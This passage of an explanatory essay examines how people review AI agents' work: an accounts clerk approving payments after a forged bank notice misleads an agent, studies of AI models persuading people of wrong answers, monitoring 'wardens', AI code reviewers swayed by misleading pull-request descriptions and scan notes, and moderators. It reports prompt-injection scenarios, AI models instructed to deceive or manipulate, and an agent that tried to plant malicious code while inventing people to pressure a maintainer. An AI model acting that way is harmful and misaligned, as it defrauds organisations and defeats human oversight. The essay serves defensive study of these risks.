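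Suppose the supplier bills £20,000 a month and takes three months to complain that it hasn't been paid. If one approval pays the invoice and saves the new account for future invoices, the attacker receives £60,000. If the approval covers only that invoice, the loss is £20,000. If the payment software also caps payments to a new account at £1,000 until the supplier confirms receipt by phone, the loss is £1,000. These limits reduce the loss even if the clerk believes the forged notice.

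The clerk also needs to see exactly what they are authorising. When OpenAI's software detects that ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user that information and asks them to confirm. A payment form should likewise show the full account number, the amount, and whether approval would change any stored record.

Limiting what an agent can do can also reduce the number of approval requests, since actions that can do little harm may not need approval. Willison (2026), a software developer commenting on Anthropic's test, accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't keep them safe. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. In the accounts department, the agent could draft payments without being able to send them or edit supplier records.

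### Two versions of the invoice request

A bad request might read: "The supplier has changed banks. I have verified the new details on its website. Update the record and pay the invoice?" The reviewer can click "Approve" or "Reject". The reviewer can't tell from the word "verified" that the agent read only a single page, and one click on "Approve" authorises both the payment and a lasting change to the supplier's record.

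A better form first asks the clerk to enter the account number from the signed contract, as before, and only then shows the agent's proposal:

| On the form | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Account in the signed contract | Full number, fetched by the payment system |
| Account the agent proposes | Full number, with the digits that differ highlighted |
| Evidence for the change | One source: a notice on the supplier's website, which outsiders may have altered |
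| Agent's notes | Same number, copied from the same notice |
| Still unconfirmed | Nobody has spoken to the supplier |
| Number to call | From the signed contract |
| What approval allows | One payment of up to £1,000 towards this invoice, with no change to the supplier's record or the agent's notes |
| Choices | Hold and call, reject, or approve after the call |

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study also wanted options besides accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion. Here, the "Hold and call" option lets a clerk act on a doubt without deciding that the change is fraudulent.

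A busy clerk could still claim to have made the call. To make this harder, the form can keep the approval button locked until the clerk types the account number the supplier reads out. It should hide the agent's version of the number during the call, so the clerk can't copy it or read it to the supplier and ask whether it is right.

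## When the AI argues for the wrong answer

An approval form shows the clerk a fixed set of facts, but many agents also have a chat window where the clerk can ask questions. Suppose the clerk asks why the supplier's new account is in another country. The agent might reply that companies often move their banking when they centralise their finances, that the notice gives a start date, and that the account number has the right format for that country. These points may all be true, but they aren't evidence that this supplier has changed banks. The attacker wrote only a two-line forgery, and the agent has turned it into an organised case that answers the clerk's objection.

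True details can make an AI's argument for a false claim hard to fault. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) imagine someone asking an AI about a false headline that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis. The AI defends the headline by describing freeze-drying and chromatography. Vaccine makers use both processes, so anyone who looked them up would find that part of the explanation correct.

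### What an argument adds to a wrong answer

An earlier version of the same work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), compared wrong answers with and without an explanation. People rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points. An explanation written by GPT-3, now a very old model, added another 0.32.

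Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison may flatter deception, because someone who already leans towards the truth has little room to move when the AI agrees with them. (The earlier version also tested trivia, and at least one answer was the wrong way round. It counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true, although flight recorders are orange. The published version covers only the headlines.)

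Explanations were less effective when they didn't logically support the verdict, with belief in false headlines about 0.35 points lower. A clerk can check whether the agent's reasons support its conclusion by asking if each would still hold had the supplier not changed banks. The account number would still have the right format, for example, so the format isn't evidence of a change.

A conversation persuades people more than a bare answer does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students reasoning questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. In one experiment, they picked for each student a question the student had answered correctly and very confidently, and had GPT-4.5 support the wrong answer. A one-line message giving that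 answer persuaded 17% of the students, while a chat of up to five minutes persuaded 42%.

### A quiz with money on both sides

People in persuasion experiments often have little reason to care whether they are right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this by paying quiz-takers for correct answers and paying human persuaders when a quiz-taker chose the answer they were promoting.

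In the main study, 888 people each answered ten two-option questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. A follow-up study tested DeepSeek v3 with a partly different set of questions.

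| Persuader | Correct when working alone | Correct when persuader argued for right answer | Correct when persuader argued for wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 17.5, compared with 7.8 for those of paid humans. Claude also helped people more than the paid humans did when it argued for the right answer. Both effects come from the same ability to persuade, so an organisation can't easily remove the danger and keep the benefit.

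DeepSeek had no clear overall advantage over people. On the types of question common to both studies, quiz-takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and humans 59.3%, a difference that could be chance. DeepSeek was no better than people at arguing for right answers, but it was better at arguing for wrong ones, where quiz-takers followed it 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for humans. This comparison is weaker than the one for Claude because the human results came from the earlier study.

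The models' advantage also shrank during the quiz. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question, which would leave it 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek started 7 points ahead and had lost almost all of its lead by then. The leads shrank mostly when the models argued for wrong answers, which suggests that some people had begun to notice when they were being misled.

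Both models date from late 2024. The closest test of a newer model is another experiment by Jones and colleagues, who compared GPT-5 with human persuaders in 2026. On the last question of each session, GPT-5 persuaded people of a wrong answer 63% of the time, compared with 33% for humans. The researchers didn't pay participants for correct answers, so this isn't a direct replication, but the results don't suggest that the problem has lessened with better models.

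### More claims, whether or not they are true

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with much stronger human opponents. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In text chats about British policy, AI shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

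The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people barely noticed the false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

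Averages from 13 groups can't establish that making more claims causes more persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) has a better design because it randomly assigned the prompts that shaped how much information a model gave. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that the number of checkable claims predicts persuasion. But a prompt can also change other things about a conversation, so the cause is still somewhat uncertain.

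Models also differ in how persuasive they are. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of four models and Grok 4 generally the least, though all four were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. A company that changes the model behind its agent may therefore change how often the agent persuades its reviewers.

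These political studies measured opinions, which have no right answers, so we can't calculate a miss rate from them. They do suggest limiting the agent to short replies, although this would probably also make it less convincing when it is right. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, a 12.9-point shift had shrunk to 1.9 points. This gives an accounts department little protection, because the clerk only has to believe the agent until the payment goes through.

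### Sincerely wrong or set to mislead

A model is *sincerely wrong* if it gives the answer its information supports, but that information is false. It is *set to mislead* if its instructions or training make it promote an answer it would otherwise reject. In the invoice example, the forged bank notice makes the agent sincerely wrong. If a hidden instruction makes the agent describe the new account as verified, it is set to mislead, even though its owner wanted an honest report.

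People find it hard to tell whether an adviser has made an honest error or been instructed to mislead them. After the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated these two explanations for their adviser's false statements on a seven-point scale. Those whose adviser had been wrong about all four earlier questions rated honest error 5.7 and instructions to mislead 5.9. They had seen the correct answer after every question, so they knew the adviser was unreliable, but they didn't know the reason.

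Human persuaders may be less convincing when they argue for an answer they don't believe. In the experiment with GPT-5, human persuaders won people over to a false answer 43% of the time when the persuaders had chosen that answer themselves in the earlier quiz, but 26% of the time when they had rejected it. Each figure is based on only about 30 conversations.

Models set to mislead also used less mathematics than when they argued for the truth, and more often began by acknowledging the other person's point. A clerk can't tell much from this, since polite, non-mathematical replies are normal in an accounts department. An agent that is sincerely wrong may give no sign of it, because it would describe a forged notice just as it describes a genuine one.

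Cross-examining the agent is not a dependable test either. On the questions that both models faced, GPT-4.5 abandoned the wrong answer in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend one, and GPT-5 never did. A sincerely wrong agent might correct itself if the clerk showed it better evidence, but it might also explain the evidence away. For instance, it could dismiss the old account number in the contract, because the contract would show that number even if the supplier really had moved banks.

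In all these experiments, researchers told the model which answer to promote, so the results measure deliberate persuasion. We don't yet know whether reviewers resist sincere errors better or worse. Jones and colleagues suggest that an adviser may persuade better when its errors are unintentional. The clerk doesn't need to know whether the agent's error is deliberate before acting, because calling the number in the signed contract works in both cases.

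### A second model that warns the reviewer

If people can't recognise manipulation, another model might be able to spot it for them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a model that reads the conversation as it happens and can send the person advice that the other AI never sees. The warden can't block messages.

In the experiment, 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding agent open, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a poor fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants had a warden throughout, and others never did. The manipulative AI was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

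With a warden, the manipulative AI's success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. The drop was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios but only 19 in hiring, where it could be due to chance.

When the AI was honest, the warden reduced the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the choice. Some of the wrong decisions were mild, since people who refused the coding agent access to a folder usually offered it the specific files instead.

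The value of a warden depends on how common manipulation is, and half the conversations in the experiment were manipulative. If both kinds of wrong decision are equally bad, these results imply that the warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If only one request in 1,000 were an attack, the warden would cause about 245 wrong decisions on genuine requests for each successful attack it prevented. When a successful attack costs £20,000, the warden is then worthwhile only if wrongly holding up a genuine request costs less than about £80. A phone call costs less than that, so a warning should prompt a call rather than an automatic rejection.

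The researchers also ran thousands of simulated conversations, with AI models in place of the people. Manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. The weak warden did nearly as well as the strong one, which is encouraging, but the simulated targets were poor stand-ins for people. Telling the targets to be sceptical also worked better than some of the wardens. Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know whether people responded to the warden's advice or just to having a warden.

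### When the warden reads the same forged notice

In the human experiment, the deception came from the AI's instructions, and the warden looked for signs of it in the conversation. An agent that has read a forged bank notice has no hidden goal for the warden to detect. It reports the change calmly and cites its source, so the warden may well stay silent. The clerk could mistake that silence for a second opinion in favour of the payment.

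Detectors also struggle with subtle persuasion. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, had language models rewrite persuasive passages and tested whether four models could identify them as persuasive. They measured F1, which combines the share of persuasive texts a detector finds with the share of its flagged texts that are persuasive. F1 was about 5% higher than on the human-written originals when the rewriting made the persuasion stronger, but about 20% lower when it made the persuasion subtler. The detectors were fairly old models classifying short passages, so a current warden that reads a whole conversation may do better.

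Letting the warden read the supplier's website as well could make matters worse. It may accept the notice as genuine, as the agent did, or follow an instruction the attacker has hidden there for it. A clerk who counted the page, the agent and the warden as three independent sources would put the odds that the notice is genuine at 64 to 1, or more than 98%, instead of 4 to 1, even though all three rely on the same forgery.

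Like the clerk, a warden needs evidence that the attacker can't alter, such as the signed contract. It could then check whether any such evidence supports the change, which is a narrower job than judging whether the agent is manipulative. In the case of the forged notice, none does, however honest the agent sounds.

### From quiz-takers to trained reviewers

Knowing more than quiz-takers may not protect trained reviewers from being persuaded of a wrong answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers but were no harder to persuade. Danry and colleagues found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Both results are weak evidence about professionals, because they rely on ordinary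 people rating themselves, and only 3% of the ratings that Jones and colleagues collected were "advanced".

Knowing the particular answer helped much more. Jones and colleagues estimate that false arguments did about as well as true ones when people were 50% sure of their own answer, but were 17 points less successful when people were 90% sure. Even an experienced clerk is unlikely to know a supplier's account number by heart, so on the one fact that matters, they are like an unsure quiz-taker until they look it up.

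The quiz-takers whose accuracy Claude lowered by 15 points were earning money for correct answers, and bonuses also did little for the radiologists and the people checking emissions tables. Higher stakes might still make reviewers more careful. None of these experiments put anyone's job at risk, as approving a fraudulent payment might.

Access to sources is probably the biggest difference. Liu and colleagues forbade people to look anything up, as did Jones and colleagues, so their results apply to a reviewer who has only the AI's word. In the warden experiment, people had the candidates' profiles or the funds' odds and fees in front of them, but the manipulative AI still succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden. Some of those people might have chosen badly without its help. The Greek teachers also had the student's exercise on the screen when they stayed too close to a wrong mark. Sources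 seem to help less when the reviewer has to weigh them, because the AI can argue about how to do so, whereas it has much less to argue about once the supplier has said on the phone that its account hasn't changed.

Repeated use could teach reviewers when to distrust an agent, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this on answers that people had got right and felt sure about. When people saw the correct answer after each question, an adviser that had been right four times in a row talked 67% of them out of a correct answer, compared with 21% for an adviser that had been wrong four times. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance. People had often resisted the adviser's earlier false arguments, but this didn't make them more wary of it later.

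Accounts clerks rarely get such prompt feedback, and most of what they do get concerns invoices that the agent handled correctly. This gives the agent the kind of track record that made advisers more persuasive when they were wrong. If the company plants test attacks among real requests, it can tell clerks the result as soon as they decide. Clerks would then have some experience of the agent being confidently wrong before a real attack.

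## Reviewing code

The accounts department relies on software as well as clerks. If a program fetches the supplier's account number from the signed contract, a bad change to the program can remove that safeguard. Most software teams guard against bad changes through *code review*, in which a developer other than the author reads a change before it becomes part of the program. The author submits the proposed change as a *pull request*, which shows the added and deleted lines, a title, and a description of the change's purpose.

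Suppose someone submits a pull request to the payment program with the description "Simplifies the account check. No change in behaviour." But the new code skips the comparison with the contract. The author could be an attacker, or an AI coding agent that an attacker's content has misled.

An AI reviewer and a human reviewer may both read that description. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that two popular AI review tools, PR-Agent and CodeRabbit, include titles and descriptions in the model's input. Reviewers of either kind may also see comments inside the code, the author's name, remarks from earlier reviewers and the results of automated scans. All three routes from the invoice example therefore exist here: a developer can believe the description, believe an AI review that repeats it, or read both and count one claim twice.

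One advantage of code over a bank notice is that a false description can't change what the program does. A developer who carefully reads the right lines, or runs them, can discover the missing check without phoning anyone, so much depends on where reviewers look.

### Starting from an AI's review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested how an AI's review affects a developer's own. They planted 48 issues, ranging from faulty logic to duplicated code, in six small programs, each in a Java and a Python version. They then analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience.

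The developers worked under three conditions. In one, they had no AI review. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automated.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
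|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence (average, 1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews led developers to report more issues, but not more of the planted ones. The extra issues were also less serious. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, though their ratings agreed only loosely. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that people found unaided 1.8, and those from GPT-4's reviews 1.6. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, but there was no sign that an AI review saved time, and even a complete one took time to read and check.

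Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and added few planted issues of their own. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers given those reviews ended up with 50%, the same share that developers typically found working alone. If the two had found issues independently, a developer who searched as hard as usual and added the results to GPT-4's list would have had about 71%.

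One explanation is that developers searched less once they had a list. Another is that GPT-4 had already found the issues that people find easily, so a normal search would have added little. The comparison can't fully separate these explanations, but the last row of the table supports the first. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in every condition, but developers who started from GPT-4's review focused on the same lines as one another, mostly those it had pointed to. A second developer who has read the same AI review may therefore help less than a team expects.

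A misled AI reviewer can therefore let a harmful line through without praising it. If it comments on ten other lines but doesn't mention the missing account check, the developer may never look there. However, Tufano and colleagues did not plant false statements in the AI reviews, so their experiment can't show how often developers would accept one.

The experiment is also small, with 24 reviews in each condition, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. A current AI reviewer would probably find more of the planted issues, which would bring the results closer to those for the complete review. Developers could still overlook any issues it missed.

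### What later studies add

Researchers have not yet replaced this experiment with a larger one on newer models. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites it as the controlled evidence, alongside an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. In that study, developers acted on many AI comments but complained that some were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written pull requests.

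A later experiment, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), did vary when developers saw the AI's review. Ten developers at the company WirelessCar each reviewed two real pull requests. For one, the AI gave a summary and its concerns at the start. For the other, it answered only when asked, partly to avoid the narrowed attention that Tufano and colleagues had found. Developers generally preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The experiment didn't measure how many bugs they found, so the arrangement they preferred may still be the riskier one. Developers are also least able to notice the AI's mistakes when a change is unfamiliar.

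Teams may choose the quicker arrangement anyway, because they have more code to review. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that writing code with AI adds to their review burden, and those who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen as signs of AI use increased. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, although they would also have less to comment on if AI tools had already fixed small faults.

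### Scores, hints and other people's comments

A score shown beside code can change how hard developers think the code is to understand. Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020), in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, showed 43 students three pieces of Java code with a made-up score for how hard each was to understand. One group saw a score of 4 out of 10 and the other saw 8. The students' own ratings moved towards the score they had seen, and the two groups differed by about 1.3 standard deviations (d = −1.29).

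The students also had to work out what the code would return for particular inputs, which tested their understanding of it. The score anchored their opinion of the code but made no clear difference to how quickly or accurately they did this task, though a study of 43 people could miss a small effect.

A hint given before the code has a weaker effect. In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022) told some of their 256 participants that an expert system had rated the difficulty of the code they were about to see as 3 or 8 out of 10. Others got no hint. For the harder of two pieces of code, students gave an average rating of 4.7 after the "easy" hint, 5.3 with no hint and 6.2 after the "hard" one. Ratings of the easier piece did not rise steadily in this way. Overall, the standardised effect of the hint was 0.165, compared with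 0.418 for the code's actual difficulty.

The researchers conclude that the hint affected students and professionals equally. But only 50 professionals took part, with as few as two in one group, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

These experiments concern readability, and developers might be better or worse at resisting false claims about security. The results still give a reason to ask reviewers specific questions. A reassuring description can anchor a developer's answer to "Does this change look safe?" because the question asks for an opinion. A developer asked "What happens if the account doesn't match the contract?" would look for the answer in the code.

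Earlier comments can also help. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review a code change and showed some of them an existing comment about one bug. The researchers expected the comment to distract people from other kinds of bug, but found no evidence that it did. The comment made no clear difference for three of the four bugs tested. The fourth was a kind that developers don't usually look for, and seeing a comment about one example made them much more likely to find another.

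This seems to conflict with what happened when developers started from GPT-4's review. But Spadini and colleagues showed a single comment, while GPT-4's reviews raised about nine issues on average, and a long review can look complete in a way that a single comment doesn't. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that an AI reviewer could remind people what to look for without giving them a full set of findings. The comments in both experiments were honest attempts to help, so neither experiment shows what a deliberately misleading comment would do.

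### Code with an AI label

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, studied whether labelling code as AI-written makes people review it more carefully. They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing four short Python files. Labels marked some sections as the work of an AI tool, but all the code came from human-written projects. Each section carried the label for some participants and not for others.

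People spent longer looking at the labelled sections. The label added about 5 seconds to a section that normally took 15, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to a more complex one. But their eyes made jumps of the same length, which the researchers treat as a sign that people read no more closely. Many participants still believed they had been more thorough. The researchers did not measure how many faults people found, so we don't know whether the extra time was useful.

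The label's effect also varied with participants' trust in AI. Those who distrusted AI checked the logic of labelled code more, while those who trusted it looked more at style. One test manager expected AI to make fewer logical errors than people and paid less attention to labelled code when short of time. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that prompt to understand the code or as a requirement to check the code against. In a real pull request, the prompt would be another unverified description.

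### How context sways AI reviewers

Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models on identical code while changing only the text around it. They varied whether the instructions stressed the benefits of clearing safe code or the danger of missing a flaw, whether an earlier scan had supposedly marked the code safe or vulnerable, and whether the author was a senior security engineer or a new junior developer. The table shows how much larger a share of the real flaws in C and C++ code four of the models detected with the alarming version than with the reassuring one, in percentage points.

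| Model | Stated consequences | Earlier scan | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +35.0 | +40.9 | +17.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | +21.5 | −9.3 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +13.6 | +28.1 | −0.7 (could be chance) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +19.9 | +4.3 | +3.8 |

The negative figures mean that a model found more flaws when given the reassuring version. GPT 5.2, for instance, seems to have checked the code more closely when an earlier scan had supposedly cleared it. A company therefore can't assume that a new model will react to an earlier verdict as its old one did.

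False alarms rose by about as much as detections, so the alarming text mostly made the models more likely to object, rather than better at spotting vulnerable code. The models were also poor at this task to begin with. When the researchers varied the author, only 49–55% of the code that the models flagged was vulnerable, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models may be easier to sway when they can't assess the code, just as people were easier to talk out of answers they were unsure of.

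Stated consequences, which come from the company's own instructions, had the most consistent effect. Stressing that correct clearances keep work moving cut detection by about 25 points on average compared with a neutral instruction, while stressing the danger of a breach changed almost nothing. A company can avoid this problem by leaving productivity out of the AI reviewer's instructions.

A team has less control over what outsiders write. When Shahriar and colleagues combined several kinds of false reassurance, a model missed up to 97% of the flaws it had previously detected, and telling it to ignore such context did not solve the problem. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports similar failures from misleading pull-request descriptions, but the relevant missed flaws were detected once the descriptions were removed.

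### Assurances get less checking than alarms

Automated scan results deserve particular care because both people and models have reason to trust them. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested 11 model set-ups with notes that appeared to come from a program that checks code for flaws. Some notes contained a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and others contained a false warning that an existing check was missing.

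One DeepSeek model detected 75% of the real flaws when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same code. In a follow-up with seven newer models, false assurances cut detection by 13 to 19 percentage points for four of them. False warnings did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy, and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

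The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. This gap wasn't mainly due to a lack of ability, because when Liu and Gao asked the model separately to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances. An assurance seems to lead a model to stop checking.

Instructions to be careful were unreliable here too. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of code, but only from 38% to 45% on a second set, a rise that could be due to chance. Checking each claim in a separate step worked better, raising the DeepSeek model's detection from 54% to 66% on new code. A second model's detection rose from 78% to 84%, which could also be due to chance.

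Some evidence suggests that the strongest models resist misleading text. Liu and Gao cite a study by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on frontier models. That study used 100 samples, so it could have missed a drop of a few points. It also tested only comments, while the studies above mostly changed the instructions, descriptions or scan results that came with the code. A model could learn to distrust an author's comments and still trust a scan. Stronger models have also appeared since Shahriar and colleagues ran their tests, so a company should test the model it uses.

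### Whether people should still review code

None of these studies gave the same misleading change to both people and models. The experiments with people measured opinions of readability, time, or issues found with honest help, while those with models measured verdicts on security. Together they show that text around the code can influence both people and models, but not that the same text would make both approve the same flaw. A software team could check this with the four-arm test, using a false description instead of the tampered page.

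*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should replace human inspection, and that several independent agents should have to agree before a change goes through. It concedes that a reviewing model may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and that instructions hidden in a pull request can manipulate an AI reviewer, though it holds that human reviewers don't face this second danger. But a false description can also mislead people, and if several agents have all read that description, their agreement still rests on one source.

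The case for human reviewers isn't overwhelming, since unaided developers missed half of the planted issues in the 2024 experiment. But a person has stopped at least one real attack. *Incident Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026, describes an AI agent that tried to add malicious code to a public software project during a test and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, but AISI warned that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

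One refusal shows that a person can resist this kind of pressure, but not how often people do. By the earlier formula, catching one attack out of one is compatible with a miss rate as high as 95%. The agent also pressured the maintainer directly, so the case gives no evidence about what a maintainer would do after a trusted AI reviewer had approved the code.

### A safer order for the review

The order in which developers read files affects what they notice. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) found that reviewers leave more comments on files that appear higher up. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find a bug if it was in a file they inspected early.

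Reading the code author's explanation first can help reviewers cover every change. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) tested a guide that took reviewers through the author's comments before the review. None of the three participants skipped a change, but the researchers noted that the guide could bias reviewers' comments. A review tool could achieve the same coverage by taking the reviewer through every changed section without showing the author's comments.

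For changes that could do serious harm, the review could run in this order:

1. **Read the code before the description.** The tool hides the description, the author's name and earlier comments, and puts the riskiest files first. The developer still needs to know what the change is for, so the tool shows the company's own request for the work.
2. **Write notes before seeing the AI's.** The developer records what the change does, any concerns, and what the code would do with a specific input, such as an account number that doesn't match the contract. The tool saves these notes.
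3. **Compare the notes with the description.** The author has to explain any mismatch.
4. **Run tests independently.** A statement that all tests passed is only another claim, and the author's own tests may leave out the case that matters. The developer runs the tests that existed before the change, adds at least one more, and does so on an isolated machine in case the code is malicious.
5. **Read the AI's review last.** The AI reviewer gets the code without the author's description. If it reports that a safety check is present, a separate step finds the line that performs the check.

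Tufano and colleagues recommend using an AI review only after a manual one, but they did not test that order. Liu and Gao tested a similar order on a model, having it judge the code before it saw the tool's notes. This helped the model use true notes but did little to protect it from false assurances, which is a reason to keep the separate check in step 5 as well.

Following the full order takes longer than starting from the AI's review, so a busy team will probably have to reserve it for code that handles payments, passwords or permissions. In the payment program, the developer would have noted in step 2 that the new code no longer compares the account with the contract. When the developer then read "No change in behaviour", they would see that the description was false and have a reason to reject the change.

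## Reviewing content moderation decisions

A content moderator, who decides whether a post may stay on a platform, often has little evidence beyond the post itself, whereas a developer who doubts a pull request can run the code. Suppose the attacker in the invoice example also posts the false bank notice on social media from dozens of accounts. The posts contain no hidden instructions, so they are attacks by content, and the moderator reads the same lie as the platform's AI.

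Moderation is a useful test case because much of the material is meant to deceive, and a model usually judges it first. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which automatic systems immediately remove posts they flag with high confidence. Trained reviewers handle the less certain flags, posts that users report, and appeals. A moderator may therefore read both the post and the model's label for it, such as "business announcement, no violation".

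Attackers also target the screening model. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for rewriting a false claim so that detectors miss it but readers still get the message. Other attacks plant documents where an automated fact-checker will look for evidence. In tests by Modzelewski and colleagues, rewriting text to make its persuasion subtler reduced detection in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian.

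### How repeated claims come to seem truer

The *illusory truth effect* is the tendency to find a claim more believable if one has seen it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* covers 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025. Moderators are unusually exposed to the effect because their job is to read false claims repeatedly. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) cites a news report in which former moderators said the work had gradually made them doubt aspects of the Holocaust.

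Lin and colleagues tested the effect on 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, who worked for TaskUs, a company that reviews content for technology firms. During a shift, each moderator rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. Half of the 48 headlines were true.

The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. That is a rise of 3.2 percentage points, or 7.1% in relative terms, and it was similar for true and false headlines. (The abstract presents the 7.1% as a rise in belief in false claims, but the two percentages cover all the headlines.)

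The effect is small. Repetition raised ratings by 0.10 points on the six-point accuracy scale, while true headlines scored 0.66 points higher than false ones. But the moderators had seen each repeated headline only once before, and Lin and colleagues cite research in which further exposures increased the effect. An attacker who posts the bank notice from dozens of accounts can easily expose moderators to it repeatedly, even if they remove every copy. An AI explanation that restates the claim might add another exposure, though nobody seems to have tested this.

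A second experiment, with 239 other moderators, tested a remedy. Some again began by rating how interesting the headlines were, while others began by rating how accurate they were. Repetition raised the ratings of false headlines by 0.09 points in the interest group, but its effect was 0.15 points lower in the accuracy group, so it had disappeared. Lin and colleagues got the same result with 997 members of the public in India and 1,184 in the Philippines.

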